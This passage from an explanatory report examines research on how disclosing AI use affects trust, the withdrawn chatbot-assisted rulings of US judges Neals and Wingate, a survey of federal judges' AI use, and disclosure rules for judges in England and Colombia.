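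An analysis that combined the experiments found that people lost less trust, though still some, if they had favourable attitudes to technology or believed that the AI was accurate. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no measurable difference. In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, a summary for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann call this a kind of hypocrisy, since people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves.

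Participants already held these attitudes, so the analysis doesn't show that an institution could reduce its losses by persuading people that its system is accurate. People who like technology may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust employers or officials generally.

Schilke and Reimann recommend making AI use normal and accepted in the workplace, and they think the loss of trust may fade as it becomes routine. Their theory predicts this, because people who no longer find AI use unusual would have no reason to question the user's commitment. Glessmer asks whether we should want such a workplace, and whether AI use is valid. If a professor's software marks tests badly, students are right to trust the professor less, and teaching them not to mind would leave them worse off.

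### Being found out

Study 13 compared people who disclosed their AI use voluntarily with people who were exposed by a third party. Clemens gives the average trust scores as 3.15 for disclosure and 2.49 for exposure. Trust was therefore about a fifth lower after exposure, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. Schilke told Ober that exposure was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". An institution deciding whether to disclose its AI use therefore has to consider how likely exposure is.

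The comparison with voluntary disclosure doesn't show how much of the extra loss comes from the person's silence and how much from hearing the news from somebody else, who may sound more like an accuser.

*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025), a conference paper, reports a separate experiment in a setting closer to government, testing public health messages on 1,500 people. When the source disclosed from the start that AI had generated a message, people found the message less credible and retained 17% less of it, but the institution kept its credibility. When the AI use came out afterwards, trust in the source fell substantially. People who were told nothing did not suspect AI, since the messages were of professional quality. As in Study 13, being found out was worse for the source than disclosing. But early disclosure in Long's experiment hurt the message rather than the institution behind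 it, a milder result than Schilke and Reimann's.

### What other researchers found

*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) found a similar loss with 547 participants. Everyone read a work email or social media post in favour of remote work by someone called JT. They then learned either that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine it, or that the tool had written it without JT. Readers found the text less trustworthy and less authentic when AI was involved, and were less willing to rely on it, yet they thought it important that people disclose AI use.

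This supports Schilke and Reimann but doesn't directly replicate their experiments. The researchers told every reader who had written the text, leaving no uninformed group for comparison, so the study measures an attribution effect. JT never disclosed anything. Sahebi and colleagues also excluded participants who couldn't say afterwards who had written the text, although real readers often miss such details.

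*Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* adds weaker support from a survey in which 406 people recalled someone else's AI use. Those who reported more AI use tended to trust the person less and to see them as less warm and less competent. The link was weaker where perceived AI literacy was higher. The survey can't rule out the possibility that people notice AI use more readily in colleagues they already distrust.

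The clearest contrary result comes from two experiments with 1,637 people in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025). Pairs of strangers played a trust game. One player received points worth ten cents each and chose how many to send to the other, who received triple that number and decided how many to return. Before the game, the second player wrote a message to win the first player's trust, in some cases with a program that suggested the next words.

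In the first experiment, each sender saw a label stating that the other player had written with AI, a label stating that the player had written alone, or no label. Neither the points sent nor the trust reported differed significantly between these groups. The data on reported trust were 37 times as likely if the labels made no difference as if they did. For points sent, the ratio was only 4, so a small effect on behaviour remains possible. In the second experiment, messages written with AI earned slightly fewer points, but disclosing the AI use did not change this.

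Reported trust didn't fall either, so the difference from Schilke and Reimann's results probably comes from the situation rather than a gap between what people say and what they do. A student expects a professor to mark the test, whereas hardly anyone expects a stranger in an online game to write every word unaided. If disclosure lowers trust by breaking an expectation, players in the trust game had few expectations for it to break. Purcell and colleagues limit their conclusion to one-off, transactional exchanges.

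Other studies found that disclosure helps when readers already suspect AI. In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) sent blog posts about food policy research to 366 people in 11 countries in Africa and South Asia, most of them highly educated. Researchers wrote some of the posts and ChatGPT wrote the others. The team told readers at random, sometimes falsely, who had written theirs. Readers rated the AI-written posts slightly lower, except when told that AI had written them. Both effects are statistically weak. Keenan and colleagues suggest that the notice removed readers' doubts about who had written the post. The notice also stated that the authors had reviewed the text and took full responsibility for it, which may have helped.

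*LLM or Human?* also found that disclosure raised trust and quality ratings among 69 readers with machine learning expertise. But the comparison group had to guess how much AI had contributed to each abstract, so they were already looking for signs of it. They were more like a claimant who suspects the office of hiding something than one who assumes a caseworker wrote the letter.

The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice and a detailed notice, and found that only the detailed notice lowered trust. The experiment had 40 readers, so it could easily have missed a small drop in trust from the one-line notice. *From AI labels to trust* tested videos, whose viewers had not been promised human work. It found that a label made the content seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on willingness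 to share it.

Most of this research comes from a few rich countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) points out that all the disclosure experiments it reviews, including Schilke and Reimann's, used American, Dutch or British samples. The food policy study is an exception. Like the Kenyan survey on law clerks, it found no loss, but both studies differ from the Arizona experiments in many ways besides location.

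### From the office to the courtroom

Courts, agencies and employers make decisions about other people, but only some of the tasks that Schilke and Reimann studied in 2025 and 2026 involved such decisions.

| Task | Who used AI | Decision about someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a test | Professor | Yes, a student's grade |
| Screening applicants (2026 interviews) | Human resources manager | Yes, who makes the shortlist |
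| Dismissing a worker (2026 experiment) | Managing director | Yes, but ChatGPT only drafted the letter |
| Writing a cover letter | Job applicant | No, the employer judges the applicant |
| Estimating a tax refund | Analyst | No |
| Advertising | Firms seeking investors | No |
| Designing graphics | Designer | No |

The grading study is the closest to a court or a benefits office, because a student usually can't choose another professor and has to live with the grade. Clemens also lists a performance review among the tasks, which judges an employee in a similar way. Hiring managers and legal analysts also took part in the 2025 experiments, but they judged someone else's AI use, so their participation isn't evidence of how the public sees lawyers or employers who use AI.

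In the dismissal experiment, participants imagined being Zac's coworker rather than Zac, who had lost his job. The letter came after the decision, and nothing in it suggested that ChatGPT had helped to choose him. This is similar to a judge using AI to polish the wording of a ruling, but not to a judge asking a chatbot whether to grant bail.

The experiments also measure trust, meaning a willingness to depend on someone. A client can replace a designer they trust less, while a defendant may trust a judge less and still accept the judge's right to decide, which Schilke and Reimann's version of legitimacy doesn't cover. Their model also leaves out the kind of legitimacy that Tyler emphasises, based on respect and dignity, which may matter most for courts. They excluded it partly because it overlaps with their measures of trustworthiness, and they recommend that later research include it.

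Schilke and Reimann expect disclosure to reduce trust more when more is at stake, but they haven't varied the stakes. They list legal case review among the settings still to be studied. Participants in their 2026 work judged someone they barely knew, and most litigants barely know their judges either.

One of their results, that people trust an AI working alone more than a person who uses AI, seems to conflict with the 2026 follow-up to Robot Court, in which participants rated the hybrid judge fairer than the algorithm. Uncertainty about roles could account for much of the difference. The hybrid procedure had clear roles and appeared to belong to the court, whereas an employee who mentions ChatGPT leaves people to guess who did what and whether the boss allowed it. A court might therefore lose less trust if its notice stated exactly what the AI and the judge each did. However, in the experiment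 with 40 news readers, the detailed notice was the one that lowered trust.

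## Two US court rulings withdrawn after staff used chatbots

Schilke and Reimann could study the exposure of AI use on its own because they invented their cases. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had worked on with chatbots. In both courts, the exposure came with invented quotations and a reluctance to explain them. Nobody measured how either episode affected public confidence, so the best evidence is the critics' objections.

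### The New Jersey opinion

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit against CorMedix, a company seeking approval for a treatment for catheter-related infections. Shareholders accused its directors and officers of misleading them about the approval process. On July 22 the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to the court about mistakes in his opinion.

Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed these mistakes in a later letter to Neals. The opinion quoted passages from earlier decisions that don't contain them, and reported that judges had let lawsuits go ahead when they had dismissed them. It also attributed two statements to the defendants that don't appear in the sources it cited. One was that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Inventing this statement was a serious mistake because the lawsuit was about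 what the company had told its investors.

Lichtman was not asking Neals to reconsider the result, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that he also did not mention AI.

Neals took the opinion off the docket (the court's public record of the case) the next day, stating only that he had entered it in error. Reuters soon reported, citing an unnamed source, that a "temporary assistant" had used an AI platform. On August 19 Neals issued a new opinion that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He wrote in a footnote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it, but did not say what had been wrong with the draft or that AI had played a part.

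### The Mississippi order

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, his order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It also quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", phrases that aren't in it, and cited written testimony from four people who aren't in the record.

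The state attorney general's office, which was defending the law, pointed out the errors on July 22. Wingate replaced the order the next day and removed the original from the docket. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*, the court stamped the new version July 20, although Wingate had signed it on July 22. The docket recorded the replacement, but the new order did not mention the withdrawn version, as Grassley (2025) later complained to Wingate.

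On July 28 the state asked Wingate to put both versions on the record. He refused on August 1, called the errors "clerical" and wrote, "No further explanation is warranted." He noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the order. Later that month he granted a preliminary injunction to block parts of the law until the case ended.

### The October letters

Grassley wrote to both judges on October 6. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI, which tools they had used, who had checked the results, and why the original rulings had disappeared from the public record. Both judges replied through Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

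Neals (2025) wrote on October 20 that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote a day later that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. Wingate did not mention any rule against this.

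Otherwise the two accounts match closely. Each judge wrote that staff had put an early draft on the docket before the usual review, and that the draft "should have never been docketed". Several sentences are nearly identical, which suggests that the judges, or people advising them, worked from a common text. Readers who want a personal account of what went wrong may find that less reassuring.

Both judges declined to restore the original rulings to the docket, saying litigants might cite them. Wingate explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to check information, not a mistake in legal reasoning. He didn't answer Grassley's question about why his own errors should count as clerical when the court had recently ordered a lawyer in another of his cases to explain under oath how false citations got into a brief.

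Grassley also made a mistake when he told Neals that the corrected opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one. The footnote did mention it, but it included none of the information Grassley wanted.

The letters were written three months after the litigants first complained. Grassley published the replies on October 23. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, he praised both judges for admitting their mistakes and called honesty "the best policy", but asked the courts for firmer and more permanent rules on AI.

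### The errors, the AI and the silence

The errors, the use of AI, and the judges' slowness to explain could each have damaged confidence in these rulings, but the critics did not give them equal weight.

| Critic | Errors | AI use | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix's lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Mississippi attorney general's office | Yes | Yes, on appeal | Yes |
| Grassley | Yes | Yes, if nobody checked the output | Yes |
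| Federal appeals court (Wingate only) | Yes | Yes, as careless use | Yes, for hiding the original order |

Every critic cited the errors. Grassley told Neals he was particularly concerned about the false quotations. In Wingate's case, he objected at length to the word "clerical" and raised a concern about procedural fairness, arguing that litigants who see such mistakes dismissed will doubt that the court is giving their cases enough care.

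The same complaint came up when the state appealed Wingate's injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over the case. At the hearing in August 2026, the state's lawyer, Anthony Shults, listed the use of AI among the issues. But the Star-Herald quotes him as saying "the problem" was that Wingate's court had called the errors merely clerical and had not answered the state's request for an explanation.

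Rob McDuff, who represents the plaintiffs, called the use of AI serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). He argued that Wingate had made up his mind before the clerk produced the draft. The dismissal letter experiment, in which ChatGPT also did only the drafting, suggests that this defence may not persuade the public.

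McDuff's defence didn't persuade the Fifth Circuit either. On October 22, 2026 it overturned the injunction and ordered the chief district judge to give the case to another judge, a power it calls extraordinary. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the proceedings were "a botch job" and that Wingate's orders were based on "falsehoods and fabrications". The judges had found that even the corrected order cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. They also wrote that they were lucky to have the original order, which they could read only because the state had filed a copy as an exhibit.

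Smith also accused the district court of ignoring the governing law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". He added that "perhaps, being charitable", the fault lay with its "AI agent". The appeals court thus treated a chatbot's mistake as a kinder explanation than bias. In Tyler's research on the courts, trust in a judge's motives matters more than almost anything else. A litigant who sees invented quotations and gets no explanation may well suspect the judge of making them up. Admitting in July that a clerk had used Perplexity would have been embarrassing, but would have given people a more innocent explanation from the start.

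Comparing the two judges can't isolate the effect of Wingate explaining less than Neals, because Wingate also made more errors and his case was politically divisive. The state's lawyers had also lost in front of Wingate and wanted a different judge. The errors didn't settle whether the rulings were right. Neals reached the same result without the false quotations, while the Fifth Circuit overturned Wingate's injunction partly because it disagreed with his reading of the law. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs could still ask for a rehearing.

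### New rules in chambers, and advice from the centre

Both judges changed how their chambers work. Neals had told staff orally not to use generative AI to research or draft opinions, and he now has a written ban that covers law clerks and interns. Wingate requires a second law clerk to review every draft before it reaches him. His staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. This rule would have caught *Cousins*, because staff could not have printed a case that doesn't exist.

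These measures are meant to catch errors. Neither judge promised to tell litigants when his staff use AI, and a court that did so would have to decide what counts as AI use. Both judges mentioned that their citation-checking software has AI built into it. Neals distinguished between using generative AI to draft text and using ordinary research tools whose AI features a lawyer can't avoid. A court with a ban like his that announced "we do not use AI" would be leaving out the AI in its research tools.

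The federal judiciary as a whole had already begun to write guidance. Conrad set up an advisory AI task force of judges, court managers and technical staff earlier in 2025. Its interim guidance went to every federal court on July 31, the day before Wingate refused to explain his order. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sets out what it recommends:

- Judges and staff should not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
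- They should check everything that AI produces, and they remain accountable for it.
- They should take extreme care when using AI on new legal questions.
- They should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

The last recommendation is far weaker than a disclosure mandate, because a judge who considers telling the parties and decides against it has still followed the guidance. Under the guidance, judges should also weigh disclosure against other concerns, including confidentiality and the integrity of the judiciary, so a judge could decide against a notice for fear that it would make a ruling look less authoritative.

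Conrad described the guidance as temporary while the judiciary works on permanent policy. He also said the task force might recommend a website where courts could share their local AI rules. Separately, a committee on the rules of evidence was considering a new Rule 707 for machine-generated opinions that parties present at trial without an expert witness. The rule would not apply to judges' own use of AI.

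Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* lists the misuse of AI tools among the hottest topics at a major meeting of judiciary leaders in September 2026. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that attempts to write court rules for AI had stalled. Officials worried about burdening litigators, could not decide how to define AI, and were moving towards shelving the project.

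### How many federal judges use AI

The Neals and Wingate cases became public because the errors were glaring. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common AI use is when nothing goes wrong. In December 2025 they emailed a short questionnaire to 502 judges, chosen at random from 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 answered.

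Among those who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They used Westlaw's AI research features most (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%). When asked what they used AI for, 110 judges replied.

| Task | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 8 | 7.3% |
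| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

So judges mostly report using AI to find and read material, the stage where the Lithuanian respondents were happiest to see automation. Very few say they let it write their rulings.

Random selection is the survey's main strength. If the 112 judges who answered were typical of all federal judges, the true share who have used AI would probably lie within about nine points of 61.6%, and the share who draft filed documents with it would probably be below 6 or 7%. But 390 of the 502 judges selected didn't answer. If none of them had ever used AI, the share among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where between them the true share lies.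 Judges who are keen on AI may have been eager to answer, and so may judges who dislike it. Comparisons between courts are even less reliable, since only six appeals judges replied.

Judges may also have understated their use of AI. The questionnaire reached them less than six weeks after Grassley published the two letters, when it would have been awkward to admit to drafting orders with a chatbot. To encourage candour, the Northwestern University researchers who ran the survey removed identifying details before sharing answers with their co-authors, who included a federal judge, Xavier Rodriguez. In a footnote to a February 2026 ruling, a Fifth Circuit judge questioned whether Rodriguez had improperly used AI in an election case. Zeller argues in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the article the Fifth Circuit judge cited did not support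 this.

Fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, but then said that they don't use AI in their work. The researchers attribute this to oversight or infrequent use. Some judges may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, and one asked whether text prediction counted.

Judges reported that 39.8% of chambers had someone other than the judge using AI for legal research, and the researchers think judges are more likely to underestimate this use than to overestimate it. Some judges didn't know whether their staff used it. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo on a question she had already researched. She found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

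One judge in five formally prohibits AI in chambers, but a prohibition is weak evidence that nobody there uses it. Neals had a prohibition in place in June 2025, when his intern used ChatGPT without telling him. If he had received the questionnaire that month, he could have answered in good faith that his staff didn't use AI.

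## Whether judges must disclose AI use: England and Colombia

Under the interim guidance for US federal courts, judges should consider disclosing their use of AI, but the choice is theirs. Judges in England and Wales don't normally have to disclose it, while Colombian judges must tell the parties and explain how and why they used the tool.

### The English rule

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges in England and Wales and to their clerks, assistants and other staff. It covers disclosure in one sentence, under which judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. The October 2025 wording is the same as in the first edition, from December 2023.

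The sentence covers all preparatory work and doesn't mention AI. The next one adds that generative AI could be a useful secondary tool for judges who follow the guidance. So the judiciary placed AI under an existing custom rather than creating a special exemption for it. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, though the guidance doesn't name any.

In return, judges are personally responsible for everything that appears in their name. They must check any AI output, and the 2025 edition adds that they must always read the underlying documents. It lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI but advises against using it for legal research or analysis.

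The guidance treats other people's AI use differently. If a litigant without a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask about it and what checks they made, but the litigant gets no matching right to ask the judge. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). A reason for treating them differently from judges is that a witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, and software could alter it without anyone noticing, whereas a judge publishes reasons that others can examine.

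On October 9, 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It complements the guidance without replacing it, so judges still do not generally have to describe their preparatory work. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement's commitment to "pilots, evaluation, training, governance and transparency, to maintain public confidence" and uphold open justice, the principle that courts work in public view.

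The statement discloses safeguards for the judiciary as a whole, such as a rule that judges may use only approved tools with web access switched off. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026), the statement also bars AI from deciding cases or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Neither news report mentions a duty to tell the parties in a particular case that AI was used.

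"Preparatory work" may soon include more than it did in 2023. The judiciary has already piloted AI for summaries, chronologies and document analysis. In June 2026 the government announced a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* lists legal research among the assistants' tasks, although the guidance advises judges against using AI for that.

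### A tax judge who explained what he had done

Christopher McNall, a barrister and part-time tax judge, chose to disclose his AI use anyway. His First-tier Tribunal decision of August 22, 2025, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), concerned eleven appeals over capital gains tax and offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to hand over documents. McNall ordered HMRC to search again for most of them but refused to make it release internal papers or its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

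The last section of the decision, "The use of AI", takes up eight of its fifty paragraphs. McNall wrote that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges access through their own secure platform, mainly to summarise the documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He also said he had not used AI for legal research and that the weighing of the arguments was "entirely mine".

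He thought the case suited AI because it was a procedural dispute that he could decide on written submissions, without a hearing and without judging anyone's honesty. He also cited a 2024 practice direction that encourages tribunals to use any available tools to produce decisions quickly.

McNall said less about why he was telling the parties. He repeated the guidance's sentence about preparatory work and wrote that it seemed appropriate "in this case" to say what he had done. This was the first decision in which he had used AI, and he may have disclosed it for that reason. If so, he might see no need to disclose it in later decisions.

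The note may also have had a legal use. The judge quoted a recent appeal ruling that a decision must show readers that the judge reached an independent judgment. Describing the AI's limited role made it harder for the losing side to argue that he had not decided the case independently.

Scottish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK. McGurk's *Use of AI in the Tribunal* (2025) found it unremarkable apart from the closing section on AI. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025), called the case an interesting example of how judges may approach AI tools. These comments don't show how the taxpayers or HMRC felt about the note. Both sides had barristers, and the dispute was over paperwork, so they may have minded less than someone whose home or liberty was at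 stake. The judiciary reissued its guidance less than seven weeks later and left the sentence on preparatory work unchanged.

### Four questions to ChatGPT in Cartagena

In Colombia the debate began with a poor family's claim against a health insurer. The Constitutional Court's judgment in the case, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), calls the mother Blanca. She asked the insurer to waive the charges for her autistic son's treatment and pay for his transport to therapy. When it didn't, she brought a *tutela*, a fast court action to protect fundamental rights. A judge ruled mostly in her favour in December 2022, and the insurer appealed.

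On January 30, 2023, a labour judge in Cartagena upheld the ruling. He set out the law and the precedents and concluded that the charges were a barrier to the boy's health care. He then said he would use AI to extend his arguments, and copied four questions and ChatGPT's answers into the judgment. The questions were whether an autistic child is exempt from the charges, whether courts should grant *tutelas* in such cases, whether the charges are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases.

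ChatGPT's answers supported the judge's conclusion, but one wrongly attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan, instead of the rules that establish it. The judge had written that he used AI to save drafting time and had checked its information. The result was sound, and the Constitutional Court later extended the boy's right to transport.

Two of that Court's judges and the national ombudsman asked it to review the case, because Colombia had no rules on judges' use of AI. The Cartagena judge testified that he had thought first of his duty of transparency and wanted to show society where the information came from. He compared his use of ChatGPT to looking up a document in a library catalogue.

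In March 2024 the Court tried ChatGPT. One member of staff asked the judge's questions word for word, another introduced himself as a Colombian labour judge, and a third as a law student. None of them received the plain yes that appears in the Cartagena ruling. ChatGPT told the first that the exemption can vary by country, and told the other two that it could depend on several factors.

The Court concluded that the answers depend on the context a user provides, so the parties learn only part of what happened from a list of questions and answers. Its test can't separate the effect of context from other causes, because more than a year had passed since the judge's questions, the program may have changed, and chatbots can answer the same question differently from one moment to the next. Any of these would still be a problem for a litigant trying to repeat what the judge did.

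### What T-323 requires of judges

The Court decided on August 2, 2024 that the Cartagena ruling was valid, because the judge had reached his decision by his own reasoning before he used ChatGPT. It added that a judge must be human and that a ruling made by AI, without a judge's own assessment, would be invalid.

The Court nevertheless found that the judge had not fully met his duty of transparency, even though he had published every question and answer. It then listed what a judge who uses AI must do. Judge McNall had no reason to follow a Colombian judgment, but his note gives a sense of how demanding the list is.

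| What T-323 asks of a judge | What Judge McNall's note contains |
|---|---|
| Tell the parties about the AI use | Yes, in the decision itself |
| Explain how the judge knows how to use the tool properly, such as through training | Cites the official guidance but mentions no training |
| Describe how the system works, including its capabilities and limits | Names Copilot Chat and says that it keeps data private, but nothing about its errors |
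| Reveal all the data used and their place in the decision | Says that AI summarised the documents, but doesn't reproduce the prompts or summaries |
| Explain why the tool was necessary and suitable | Yes on suitability; on necessity, cites only the official push for speed |
| Explain all this clearly, completely and specifically | Clear, but says he used AI "principally" for summaries, which leaves other uses open |

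The Court defined transparency as showing where and how a judge used the results of an AI tool, so that those affected know about it and have a real chance to contest it. It required this disclosure from judges generally while they waited for official guidelines.

The Court gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers Colombia's courts, four months to issue those guidelines. It also told the council to send the judgment to every judicial office, and the council produced a plain question-and-answer guide to it (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). According to a summary by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the guidelines that followed require judges to verify AI output, disclose their use of AI and keep a detailed record of it. They also made Colombia the first country to implement UNESCO's guidelines on AI in courts. In 2026, the Philippine Supreme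 Court adopted a similar framework, which requires disclosure "in appropriate instances", according to the law firm Cruz Marcelo.

T-323 is less clear about what happens to a judge who discloses too little. The Cartagena judge was criticised, but his ruling stood. The Court tested the ruling's validity by his reasoning and treated openness about ChatGPT as a separate duty. A litigant who proves that a notice was incomplete may therefore get the court to acknowledge the fault and still lose the case.

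### The case against a duty

Judges already rely on judicial assistants to find precedents or summarise evidence, without describing that help in their judgments. The English guidance gives no reason for its sentence on preparatory work, but the natural defence is that if a judge has checked the material and made the decision, it shouldn't matter whether a judicial assistant or a program prepared it. The Kenyan survey suggests that the public may agree, at least about legal research.

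A duty to disclose could also intrude on deliberation. A judge inclined to rule for a tenant might ask Copilot for the landlord's best argument, reject it and rule for the tenant. If she had to publish the exchange, the landlord could quote Copilot's argument on appeal as one she had failed to answer. Judges who expected this might stop testing their views this way, and their decisions would be worse. Judges keep their discussions with clerks confidential for the same reason. A notice saying only that a judge had used AI would do little harm, but T-323 calls for unrestricted disclosure of the data used.

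The third argument is that the parties can test the published reasons without knowing how the judge prepared them. Whether a statute contains the exemption doesn't depend on who looked it up. In New Jersey and Mississippi, lawyers found the invented quotations by reading the rulings, months before either judge admitted that his staff had used AI. Anyone who checked Law 1753 could have found ChatGPT's mistake without knowing that ChatGPT had made it.

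Disclosure also takes time. Colombia's Constitutional Court worried that a judge who searches with AI and then verifies the results may end up with more work. A six-part explanation would add to that work, and the country's courts are already congested.

### The case for a duty

Readers of a judge's published reasons can find a false citation, but they can't see what an AI summary left out. In VP Evans, the taxpayers relied on letters from 2009 and 2011 that seemed to contradict HMRC's position, and McNall discussed them in his decision. If an AI summary had omitted the letters and a less careful judge had relied on it, it would have looked as though the judge had read them and thought them unimportant, and the taxpayers would have had no reason to suspect the software.

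The taxpayers could still have appealed on the ground that the judge ignored important evidence, and judges who work without AI overlook letters too. But an appeal court may assume that a judge who doesn't mention a document has considered it and given it little weight. Taxpayers who knew about the summary could ask what was in it, and would have a better chance of showing that the omission was accidental.

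The English requirement to read the underlying documents is meant to prevent this kind of error. It depends on judges following it when they are short of time, even though the appeal of a summary is that it saves reading. The parties can't check whether a judge has read everything, and under the English rule they may not know that the judge used AI.

The comparison with clerks also has limits. The court chooses and trains a clerk, and a judge who doubts a memo can ask the clerk to explain its reasoning. The court can discipline a careless clerk, and a party can object to one who used to work for the other side. The Constitutional Court pointed out that Colombia's courts had no control over how ChatGPT 3.5 worked or what data its maker had trained it on, and the court's own test showed how much the answers could vary. A company suing Microsoft might well want to know if its judge had summarised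 the evidence with Copilot, which is a Microsoft product.

The English reply is that the judge is responsible either way. Colombia's T-323 also requires an identifiable human to answer for the decision. But judges can exercise that responsibility better when they know the helper's weaknesses. After a year with the same human assistant, a judge has a fair idea which of the assistant's memos need careful checking. An AI supplier can change its program overnight, so what the judge has learned about the program's mistakes may no longer apply.

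The argument from clerks is therefore most convincing for legal research, where the results appear in the judgment and anyone can check them. It is least convincing for summaries of evidence and submissions, which the English guidance recommends as a use of AI and which McNall used it for. A narrower disclosure duty could cover only those summaries. The judge would name the tool, list the documents it summarised and confirm having read the originals, without publishing any prompts. That would give the parties something to contest and keep most of the judge's deliberation private.

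### Public confidence and judges' behaviour

Neither rule came with evidence of its effects. The judiciary publishes the English guidance partly to promote public confidence, but the guidance cites no evidence that it does so. T-323 is a judgment about rights, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System* (Herrera, 2024) describes its focus as judicial independence, impartiality and due process. A litigant has those rights whether or not disclosure makes her trust the court more, so the Court's argument doesn't depend on a gain in perceived legitimacy.

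Evidence about judges' behaviour is no better. The Cartagena judge explained his use of ChatGPT when no Colombian rule required it, and McNall disclosed his AI use under a rule that made disclosure optional. Both men were enthusiastic about technology, or at least willing to be seen using it. The Cartagena judge taught law and had helped create an online front desk for his court during the pandemic. The two judges' choices are a poor guide to what a more cautious judge would do, and their AI use became known only because they disclosed it.

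In England, the lack of notices is hard to interpret. McNall's decision was apparently the first published with such a notice, and it came 20 months after the judiciary first told judges that AI could be a useful secondary tool. Perhaps hardly any judges had used AI for their decisions, or perhaps many had and followed the custom of not describing preparatory work. In Colombia, a judgment without a notice should mean that the judge didn't use AI, if judges obey the rule.

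Schilke and Reimann's experiments, conducted outside the courts, suggest that Colombia's rule could reduce trust in its courts somewhat, though less than if undisclosed AI use were exposed. Researchers could test this more directly by showing some readers McNall's full decision and others a version without the eight paragraphs on AI. A third group could read a note that met all of T-323's requirements, to find out whether the extra detail reassures people or worries them.

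Colombia is better placed than England to learn whether judges disclose their AI use. T-323 ordered the council to set up a system for monitoring AI use in the courts and to publish the results, and urged it to identify the cases in which judges had used AI. Those results, combined with an anonymous survey of judges, could show how many of the judges who use AI tell the parties.

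## Arbitration: an annulled award in Quebec and an AI arbitrator chosen by the parties

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. Courts normally enforce the decision, called an award, without reviewing whether it was right. An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' consent to the procedure and usually to that particular person, whereas litigants must accept whichever judge the court assigns.

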